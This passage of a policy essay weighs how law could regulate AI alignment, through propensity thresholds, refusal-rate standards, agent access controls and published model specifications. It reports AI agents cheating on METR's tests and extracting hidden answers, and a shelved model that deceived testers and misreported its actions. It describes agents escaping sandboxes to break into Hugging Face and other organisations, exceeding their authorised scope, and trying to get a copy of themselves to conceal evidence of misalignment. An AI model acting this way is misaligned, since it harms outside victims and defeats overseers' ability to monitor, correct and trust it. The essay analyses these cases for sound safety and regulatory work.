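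This argument fails once a model exceeds the capability ceiling. OpenAI already rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, so nobody can rely on the model being unable to carry out cyberattacks. Safety then depends on its safeguards and its tendency not to attack. The code's compulsory tiers therefore omit alignment for the models where it matters most.

OpenAI does test propensities. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a long chapter on matters such as whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users, separate from the chapter on Preparedness levels. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports one propensity as a number. When given a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

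The code would allow a signatory to build such a number into a tier. For example, the signatory could promise stricter controls for any model that can exploit unknown flaws without help and also exceeds its authority in more than one in 1,000 runs of a named test. Whether a model crossed that threshold would depend heavily on the test, though, since Astra attacked outsiders in 29.2% of runs in AISI's simulation.

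### China's pass rates

China already has numerical limits on how a model behaves. They appeared first in TC260-003, a 2024 document from a national standards committee, and then in the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is a translation of the later text.

| What the test measures | Smallest sample | Limit | Place in the 2025 standard |
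|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of 31 listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% | Main text |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% | Appendix "for reference" |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% | Appendix "for reference" |

The 2024 document, which CSET also translated, made all three limits mandatory. The main text of the 2025 standard keeps only the 90% limit. The standard also requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to elicit illegal content, and to answer all others.

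The 31 risks mostly concern what a text contains. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to subvert state power, and nine are forms of discrimination. The others include disclosing trade secrets, defaming people, and giving inaccurate answers in sensitive services such as medical information. None covers an agent that exceeds its authority or deceives its developer. The rates limit a model's propensity to produce forbidden text, but a model could score 100% and still delete a user's files.

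The pair of refusal rates is well designed. With only the first, a provider could pass by making its model refuse almost everything. The second set of questions prevents this, and it has to include questions about China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by avoiding sensitive subjects altogether. An alignment rule would need a similar pair of rates.

The 90% figure is less demanding than it looks. It allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, although the rate in ordinary conversation should be lower because the questions target the listed risks. A model below the threshold can also pass by chance. If the questions are independent, a model with a true rate of 89% has about a one-in-six chance of reaching 90% on a sample of 1,000, so a provider that kept drawing new samples would probably pass before long.

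The provider also controls much of the test. It builds the question bank and, under the 2024 document, may run the assessment itself, with at least three senior signatures on the report. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to optimise the model and then testing it again. If the same questions appeared in the final assessment, a good score would mostly show that the training had worked on those questions. Monthly updates to the bank reduce this problem, but the provider writes the updates too. CSET's introduction to its translation says it is unclear how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies and the speed of their model releases.

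### How to score a model that cheats

METR's main measure of capability is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Sol's measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

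| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given; far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

If a law required extra safeguards at a time horizon of 50 hours, Sol would be below the threshold by the first method and above it by the other two. METR considers none of the figures robust. Counting cheating as success overstates the model's ability, but counting it as failure may understate that ability, because the model might have been able to complete the task without cheating.

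Under the standard method, a model that often cheats gets a lower capability score, so its cheating could keep it below a threshold that triggers a duty meant to protect people from it. Its developer would then have less reason to fix the cheating before the test.

METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI. This was a reasonable expert judgement, but it was not a measurement. A rule with a numerical threshold should therefore provide for cases where the measurement fails. It could treat the threshold as crossed if accepted scoring methods disagree about whether the model has crossed it, unless the developer produces better evidence. The consequences of a failed test would then fall on the developer, which can most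 easily repair the test.

### The short life of a benchmark

Even a sound test can quickly become useless as a threshold. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model must work out the goal and rules for itself. People can solve all of them. At the benchmark's release in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

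A lawmaker who in March had chosen a score of 50% as a sign of remote danger would have seen a model reach it in less than six months. The EU code's drafters suggested reviewing it about every two years, which is long enough for a benchmark to go from nearly impossible to nearly solved several times over. ARC Prize, which designed the benchmark, had expected models to need more moves than people even when they solved a game, but Astra, at maximum effort and in its best setup, used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels.

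That setup was the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for keeping track of earlier reasoning. With it, Astra scored up to 99.9%. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7%, well above its best result on the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. An 80% threshold would have covered Astra only on the Provider Adapter harness. The difference also misled the press. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness.

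Legislators can avoid part of this problem by describing the dangerous capability in the statute and letting an agency update the list of tests and passing scores. OpenAI's definition of Critical is worded this way, so it would remain usable if any single benchmark were retired. The agency would still need enough experts to replace tests as fast as new models make them obsolete.

### When the measure becomes the target

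In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 jumped when OpenAI changed the settings, even though the benchmark had no legal force. A legal threshold would give developers a stronger reason to target the score itself.

When a high score on a capability test triggers a duty, companies would want to score low. But they also want high scores to advertise to customers, so a regulator can compare the results a company files with those it advertises. A company that filed 62.7% and advertised 99.9% would have to explain the difference.

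Propensity tests offer no such check, because regulators and customers both want low rates of misbehaviour. A developer can lower the rate by making the model behave better or by training it, perhaps unintentionally, to hide what it does. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's bad behaviour was fairly open, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. It added that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad propensities, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Incidents OpenAI had shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment.

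A limit on propensity still has to trigger the duty when the measured rate of misbehaviour is high, because the reverse would reward developers for visible misbehaviour. But an agency shouldn't rely on a low test rate alone. It could also ask for records of incidents from the developer's internal use of the model, where the model is less likely to treat its situation as a test, and investigate any large gap between those records and the test results.

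### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. The model also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

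A rule based only on capability would probably not have stopped this release. OpenAI put both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the market with a Critical rating in cybersecurity, and the model between them presumably belonged in the same tier. OpenAI held it back because of its propensities. A legal version of that decision might read:

*A developer shall not release a model unless, in tests that the agency chooses, the model stays within its authorised scope in at least A% of runs, reports its actions accurately in at least B%, and completes at least C% of the tasks.*

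B is the easiest to measure, because testers can compare the model's report with the log of what it did. A is harder because it depends on a definition of scope. C addresses a trade-off that Jain described. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had got better at avoiding "model laziness", meaning it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. The same persistence may have led it to exceed its limits. Without C, a developer could pass by releasing an agent that gave up at the first obstacle.

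The drafter would still have to choose the numbers. She could avoid this by banning any model that does worse than its predecessor, but that rule would favour developers whose last model was bad and be too strict on those whose last model was very good. For example, GPT-6 Astra had a 0% failure rate in OpenAI's own test of scope, so a single failure would block its successor.

The word "release" needs a definition too. Jain said that OpenAI's bar is particularly high when models go to users, which suggests that OpenAI may accept more risk inside the company. A ban on public release alone would let employees keep using a model that had failed and give it access to the company's code and systems. The EU code covers development and use as well as sale, so a drafter could borrow its scope.

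The rule would also have to set conditions for ending the ban. OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model, and seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Under a legal rule, the new model would have to pass the tests that the old one had failed, with fresh tasks so that training on the old failures wouldn't be enough to pass.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a motion for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety verification. The injunction would add an outside checker, but a judge who granted it would still have to decide which tests the checker should run and what result should keep a model off the market.

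## Access controls on users, model weights and agents

A developer whose model crosses a threshold can restrict access to it instead of withholding it entirely, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Access controls can apply to users, model weights or agents, and only one of these three kinds does much to address misalignment.

User access controls determine who may use a model and which of its functions. They mainly address misuse, for example by a criminal who wants help breaking into a company. Weight security restricts who can obtain the model's weights. It mainly addresses theft, which matters because a thief with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Agent permissions determine what the model itself may access, such as files, networks, accounts and tools. They limit the harm that a misaligned model can do, even when its user has good intentions.

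Vetting users and securing model weights do not by themselves protect a developer against its own model. In three serious containment failures in 2026, the people running the models were authorized to use them, but the agents had more access than they should have had.

### Who may use the model

In a staged release, a developer first gives a model to a small group, such as vetted users, and widens access as monitoring results come in. The developer might also keep the weights private at first. The European Commission's code of practice lists staged release among its examples of safety measures.

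OpenAI released Astra in stages in September 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government, organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cybersecurity. OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI planned to monitor how the model performed with this group before widening access through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for defensive security work.

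OpenAI had split that programme into two tiers to gain more control over how organisations use its models, according to ITPro. OpenAI checks users' identities, requires phishing-resistant logins, limits users to approved purposes and monitors their activity, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI Daybreak Aims to Find, Fix, and Verify Software Vulnerabilities Faster*. The model behaves differently in each tier, but the safeguards still block requests for help with acts such as stealing credentials or attacking other people's systems.

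Refusal training alone wouldn't make it safe to give everyone the full version. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a user rephrased a request ten times and each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be about 59% (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and filters or monitoring may catch the user first. Vetting still helps because it keeps out many of the people who would keep trying.

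A law could require a developer to verify the identity and purpose of everyone who gets access to a restricted function, and to record each decision. An inspector could check compliance by asking for the records of fifty accounts. It would be harder to judge whether the developer had chosen the right people. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream, which gives it a commercial reason to admit customers. Favouritism would be easier to spot if developers published their criteria and gave the regulator a confidential list of users.

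Vetting users does little about misalignment and can increase exposure to it, because trusted users often get model versions with fewer safeguards. The models in all three containment failures were running without their usual protections against cyber misuse. A law that lets vetted users use a less restricted model should therefore also regulate what the model can access on those users' systems.

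### Who can get the weights

No computer system is secure against everyone, so a useful security rule has to specify the attacker. In a 2024 report on protecting model weights, RAND, an American research organisation, set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers a developer can withstand. The first level covers amateurs, the second covers professionals looking for easy targets, and the third covers criminal syndicates and insiders. The fourth covers ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies, and the fifth covers their highest-priority operations.

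The EU code uses the same idea in its Security Goal, the developer's own statement of whom its defences must keep out. The goal must cover insiders, other attackers the developer expects, and "non-state external threats", which the code defines by staff, time and money at roughly RAND's third level. The code doesn't expressly require protection against states, but the developer must take its models' current and expected capabilities into account. A company with a model at OpenAI's Critical level would struggle to argue that no state wanted the model.

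The European Commission's code requires the developer to keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased model weights, and to set up alerts for copying to devices it doesn't manage. The developer must also check at least every six months which people and programs have access. An inspector could look for weights on machines missing from the register, or copy a harmless file of the same kind to an unmanaged device and see whether an alert goes off.

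The code also suggests limiting how fast data can leave the systems that use the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy it, which gives the security team time to notice. A lower limit would give the team more time but might also interfere with legitimate use.

A standard based on the attacker's resources gets stricter as attackers' tools improve. Ten professionals with Astra can presumably do more than the same ten could in 2024, so a developer whose defences haven't changed may no longer meet the standard. A drafter should specify that testers may use current AI models, because the developer will otherwise argue that the standard doesn't allow it.

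The code's security duties end when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. They also don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can take down the download page but can't find and delete the copies people have already made. Anyone with a copy can train the refusals out of it, and the filters and monitoring on the developer's servers no longer apply. The code's remedies for a model that turns out to be too dangerous include withdrawing or recalling it. That works for a model on the developer's own servers, but for published weights it would only stop new downloads from the developer. A regulator who wants to influence the release therefore has to act before publication. Open release isn't always a mistake, though, because it also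 lets outside researchers study a model without asking permission.

The code explicitly requires sandboxes as one of these security duties. The stated purpose is to stop a model from copying its own weights out of the company, so the requirement lapses when the weights are public. That makes sense for preventing theft, but an agent can attack another company whether or not its weights are public. If they are public, the only remaining duty would be the general one to take "appropriate" safety measures.

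### What the agent may reach

Rules on agent permissions can be fairly specific. Several of the rules below resemble measures that Anthropic and OpenAI adopted or recommended after the failures of 2026.

| Control | A possible rule | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each agent has its own credentials, which open only what its task needs | Compare a sample of agents' permissions with their tasks |
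| Network isolation | An agent has no internet access unless a named person has justified it; staff test the isolation before every run | Try to connect to an outside address from inside the sandbox |
| Approval | A person must approve certain actions first, such as publishing code, opening an account, contacting an outsider or deleting data | Match these actions in the log with the approvals |
| Logging | The system records every action where the agent can't alter the record | Carry out a known series of actions and see whether they all appear |
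| Shutdown | Named staff can stop any run, and must do so if they can't explain an alert within a set time | Trigger an alert without warning and time the response |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds a rule that the prompt should list what is in and out of scope and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has left a connection open by accident, the claim is false but the instruction still applies. An inspector could check compliance by reading the prompt.

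Approval is the hardest of these controls to get right. In AISI's simulation, Astra sometimes treated a generic automated reply as permission to attack, so a rule should require a named person to approve a specific action. But if an agent sends that person hundreds of requests in a day, they will probably stop reading them, so the list of actions that need approval has to be short.

A second AI model can review the rest. OpenAI's Codex has a mode in which another model examines actions that need extra permissions. In early tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run tested, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026). Anthropic's equivalent would have blocked two of the company's three main incidents. These results justify using automated review, but a law shouldn't accept it as the only safeguard.

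The rules also have to apply before a model is released. A duty that began at release would not have covered any of the three containment failures, which happened during tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

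OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. They got online by exploiting flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages and had internet access. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also downloaded four private code repositories.

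The agents' access did not follow the principle of least privilege. Many agents shared one credential for the package service and used it to leave each other messages, at first without exploiting any flaw. The isolation was also incomplete, because OpenAI had restricted the agents' own connections more tightly than those of a service they could use.

OpenAI also had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting unauthorized internet access. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face began, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

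On 5 July, after the package service failed, OpenAI took it offline and began to tighten its security. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders handling the incident hadn't understood how significant the message board was. OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

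The shutdown rule in the table might have prevented the attack, since staff would have had to stop by default when nobody could explain an alert. OpenAI has since adopted something similar. Its monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

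### Anthropic's three breached organisations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had broken into three real organisations in six runs. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environments. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

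In one case, a model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into a company's application, and stopped when it identified the target as real.

The isolation rule existed here, but someone had misconfigured the environment and nobody had checked it, so the models could reach the internet without having to break out. Anthropic says that testing every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs live could have revealed the problem sooner. It also admits that it relied largely on a single layer of defence.

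The logs were complete enough to reconstruct what had happened, but nobody had read the relevant ones in time. In a later alignment assessment, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, that was discovered only in August. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. A logging rule therefore needs a deadline for reviewing the logs, because even a complete record of an attack does little to help the victim if nobody reads it for seven months.

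### The UK institute's open connection

In AISI's July exercise, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's two unsanctioned actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 must have taken unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

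The agents needed the internet to download tools, and AISI hadn't expected them to use it against outsiders. Nobody had told them not to, and no monitoring was designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The activity began on 25 July. A general security alert revealed it on 28 July, and AISI ended all the runs within an hour. In the most serious case, the maintainer of an open-source project rejected an agent's malicious code. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

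AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It had considered open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider soon enough. A rule that only required a written justification might not have helped, because one written for an earlier model could have remained on file. Permission for open access should expire whenever the evaluator switches to a more capable model.

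Impossible or apparently impossible tasks also contributed to the failures at OpenAI and AISI. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led agents to believe that they could succeed only by going out of scope. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every task is solvable before they run it. An inspector could check this by asking for a worked solution. This would make agents less likely to overstep, but some of AISI's agents did so even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

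### Are access controls easier to legislate?

The usual argument for regulating access instead of alignment is that inspectors can check access controls directly. They can read a list of permissions or try a connection without deciding what goals the model was meant to have. Evaluation awareness also matters much less, because a blocked connection stays blocked whether or not the model detects the test.

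This is mostly right, but she has to observe what the agent can actually reach. In Anthropic's prompts, she would have read that there was no internet access. That was wrong, and a simple connection test would probably have exposed the error within minutes. In OpenAI's settings, she would have seen that the agents had no direct connection, which was true but not enough. The agents could have passed the same test, because the way out depended on flaws that nobody had found yet.

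A law can therefore require specific precautions and tests with some confidence, but it can't guarantee that no agent will escape. Anthropic recommends having the model try to escape before an evaluation, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This is a sensible test, but it has some of the same weakness as alignment tests, because a model that didn't try hard would make a weak sandbox look strong.

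Access controls also don't show that a model is aligned. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When Anthropic recreated the situation in simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but Mythos 5 would have been just as reckless, and Anthropic might not have found out.

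The same model can also be much safer in one setting than in another. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its commercial products. A regulator could reasonably treat that as evidence about the product, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model would do with different instructions and wider permissions.

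More seriously, the controls may become less effective as models get more capable. Anthropic's models used access that had been left open, but OpenAI's found flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker had known about. Running many agents also raises the risk. If each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out, and 1,200 agents try independently, there is about a 70% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰). If the agents can leave each other messages, one that finds a way out may enable all the others to follow.

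OpenAI's answer is to use several controls that don't depend on each other. It now has one set of network controls around the sandbox and another around the wider computing cluster. If two barriers each fail once in 100 attempts, both will fail together only once in 10,000, provided that the failures are independent. They won't be if both barriers rely on the same password or software. A law could require independent barriers, and an inspector could switch off one in a safe test to see whether the other still held. But the test would show only that the barriers could withstand the methods she tried, so she would have to repeat it with each more capable model.

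Controls on users and weights, such as vetting Astra's users, will also prevent less misuse once anyone can download a model as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach that level soon. Agent permissions will still be useful, because a company that uses an open model can limit what the model can access.

Access controls can also restrict people who pose little danger. Axios reports that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse. A security researcher outside the trusted programme may have to apply for permission to do ordinary work, and could be refused. A law that requires vetting should give applicants a deadline for a decision, reasons for a refusal and a way to appeal. Isolating agents can also make research less informative, since an agent without internet access may behave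 differently from one in real use. AISI is trying to keep its tests realistic by allowing a limited set of connections.

Small firms have a different problem, a shortage of staff. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work for a time in 2026, and many companies don't have 150 engineers. A law could base the duties on what a firm's agent can access instead of exempting small firms. A firm whose agent has no internet access and no valuable credentials could need only a connection test and a log, while a firm that lets its agent publish code would need live monitoring.

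A small firm could also rent an already inspected sandbox from a specialist. But Anthropic's incidents happened in environments built by an outside specialist, so the law would have to specify which company tests the isolation before each run and which is liable if nobody does.

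## Published behaviour rules and readable reasoning

Access controls limit the damage a misaligned agent can do without improving its behaviour. Two other rules would address behaviour more directly. The first would require developers to publish a model specification, which states how they want their model to behave, and to test the model against it. The second would require them to keep the model's chain of thought informative. The chain of thought is the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts, and an observer who reads it can sometimes spot misbehaviour before it happens.

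A regulator can't judge whether a model is aligned, in the sense of doing what its developer intends, unless the developer has written those intentions down in a specification.

### What the EU code asks for

Measure 7.1 of the EU code, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, requires a signatory's Model Report to include a specification that states the principles the model should follow, how it should prioritise different kinds of principles and instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse. The specification must also include the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message.

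The measure doesn't require the developer to publish the specification or to test the model against it. Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that other parts of the code do require signatories to evaluate and report behaviours that bear on a systemic risk, such as manipulating people. Chan thinks there is probably no such duty for other behaviours.

The system prompt may be the easiest part to enforce, because an inspector can compare the reported text with the text in use. Chan recounts that an unauthorised change to the system prompt led xAI's Grok to make frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025. xAI's risk framework from the following month described no measures to prevent another unauthorised change.

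### A rulebook and a constitution

According to Chan, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published model specifications. A legal commentary on Mondaq contrasts Anthropic's 84-page "constitution" from January 2026, which ranks values and explains the reasons for them, with OpenAI's Model Spec, a set of prescriptive guidelines that OpenAI updates several times a year.

The Model Spec has a "chain of command" that ranks instructions by who gave them. In one of OpenAI's test cases, a company has told the model to answer every message with a single haiku, and a user then asks for three. The model should write one, because the company's instruction outranks the user's. A tester can easily check that. It is harder to check whether a model has weighed its values sensibly, although explaining the reasons may guide the model better in situations that nobody foresaw.

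### Measuring adherence

Researchers measure adherence to both documents in much the same way. They write test prompts for each clause, often with a model's help, and give them to the model under test. Another model then judges whether the answers comply.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 2,360 prompts and set the modest standard that a developer's model should satisfy the developer's own published rules when the developer's own model is the judge. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) published OpenAI's 596-prompt test of its own models. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026), a workshop paper from the company Confidential Core AI, tested each rule with four prompts, ranging from a direct request to an adversarial one.

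| Study | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each on its developer's text | Adherence of 82%, 76% and 64% |
| Guo and Wolfe | OpenAI models on the Model Spec | 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Rhodes and Singer | GPT-4o on the Model Spec's hard constraints | Failed 36.2% of prompts; broke 70.7% of rules at least once |
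| Rhodes and Singer | Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet on the hard constraints in Claude's Constitution | Failed 0% and 3.4% of prompts; broke 0% and 9.1% of rules at least once |

These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because each developer's model was tested against different rules. The Google rules used in *SpecEval* date from 2022 and may no longer apply to its models. Rhodes and Singer tested every model against both current documents, and all of them scored higher on Claude's Constitution. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with no connection to either text, scored 12.3 points higher on it, the same gap as GPT-4o's. The Constitution therefore seems easier to score well on, at least in the parts they tested.

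That doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's failures, since the two Claude models failed only about 19% of prompts on OpenAI's hard constraints. GPT-4o's age explains some of the difference, because the snapshot Rhodes and Singer tested was sixteen months older than that version of the Model Spec. On a smaller set of prompts, the newer GPT-5.5 failed 31.7%, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o and 22% to 23% for the Claude models.

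The choice of judge also changes the scores. On a sample of GPT-4o's answers, Rhodes and Singer's main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, found violations in 35.0%. Two replacement judges, one from Google and one from OpenAI, found them in 22.5% and 42.5%. The lower figure is presumably from the Google judge, which was more lenient overall. Under a legal limit of 30%, GPT-4o would have passed with one judge and failed with the other two. The ranking of models barely changed between judges, so the scores are a safer basis for comparing models than for setting a pass mark. The violation rates are probably also too high, because the software that extracted the rules tended to drop their qualifications.

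OpenAI's test is thin in a different way, with only 596 prompts for 225 clauses, or fewer than three per clause. Even if a model passes three independent prompts for a clause, its true failure rate could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The prompts also cover only text conversations in everyday situations. OpenAI tests agents internally with other evaluations, but Chan found that the system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, didn't include a clear evaluation of whether the model paused for approval when it should. The public test therefore provides little evidence about whether models follow the clauses most relevant to the containment failures of 2026.

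### Vague clauses, conflicts and rewrites

Chan warns that a norm of publishing adherence results could push developers to make difficult clauses vague or leave them out. If a developer's whole specification were "The model shall be helpful and act responsibly," almost any answer would comply, and the developer could report excellent adherence.

Exactly worded rules can fail too. A clause in the Model Spec on imminent harm required the model to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues found that the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though the person in danger needed it. Training a model on those scores would make it worse in an emergency. Each clause should therefore come with human-labelled examples of good and bad answers, like those Guo and Wolfe used to check their scoring instructions.

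Conflicts between principles are harder to fix. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. Two models judging whether the answer complied with OpenAI's Model Spec reached opposite but defensible conclusions. OpenAI's o3 found that it complied because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet found that it didn't because leaving out established science made it inaccurate.

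Three judges assessed 5,000 answers in that study, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the scenarios where OpenAI's five models disagreed most, a majority of judges faulted all five 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where the models disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of these failures to contradictions in the rules. Fining a developer for every failure would then punish it for breaking rules that no model could keep. It would be fairer to make the developer publish a ruling on which principle prevails when they conflict, and to hold later models to it.

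A developer can also improve its score by weakening the rules. If "ask before deleting files" becomes "normally ask before deleting files", the same model may go from 90% adherence to 99%. Not every change weakens the rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced a major update that put more weight on intellectual freedom, which changes what counts as a wrongful refusal. But outsiders need to be able to tell whether a score rose because the model improved or because the rules became easier to follow. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that some of the improvement in OpenAI's newer models was to be expected, because the Model Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older ones.

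A checkable duty might read:

*Before release, a developer shall publish a numbered specification that covers every subject on the agency's list, gives labelled examples for each clause, and states which clause prevails in a conflict. For each clause, it shall publish a test result or its reason for not testing. The agency shall repeat a sample of the tests with its own prompts and judges. For a year after a clause changes, the developer shall report results under both the old and the new wording.*

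The agency's list stops a developer from leaving out an awkward subject, such as staying within authorised scope. An inspector could check most of the other requirements from the documents, and the agency could fine a developer for a missing or false report. The repeat tests would cost more, because people would have to settle the answers on which judges disagree. On Zhang and colleagues' difficult cases, pairs of judges disagreed on 23% to 32% of answers, so a sample of 1,000 could leave a few hundred to settle. The draft sets no pass mark because the score still depends too much on the judge.

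### Law as the yardstick

Even with a list of compulsory subjects, the developer would write most of the specification. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, from January 2026, proposes using law as a source of the rules. An AI system would follow the laws that would apply to a person doing the same thing, whether or not those laws bind AI. For example, a sales agent wouldn't make fraudulent claims, and a coding agent wouldn't break into computers. The paper also suggests borrowing methods of legal interpretation for unclear clauses, and ideas from agency law, which sometimes requires a human agent to ask the person she works for what they meant.

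Legislatures make law in public, courts test its wording in real disputes, and a developer can't rewrite it before a release. The EU code's term "lawlessness" relies on the same comparison with a person, but the code lists it only as a possible source of risk. Chan notes that failure to follow the law is not one of the four risks every signatory must assess, so a signatory might never have to report how often its model breaks the law.

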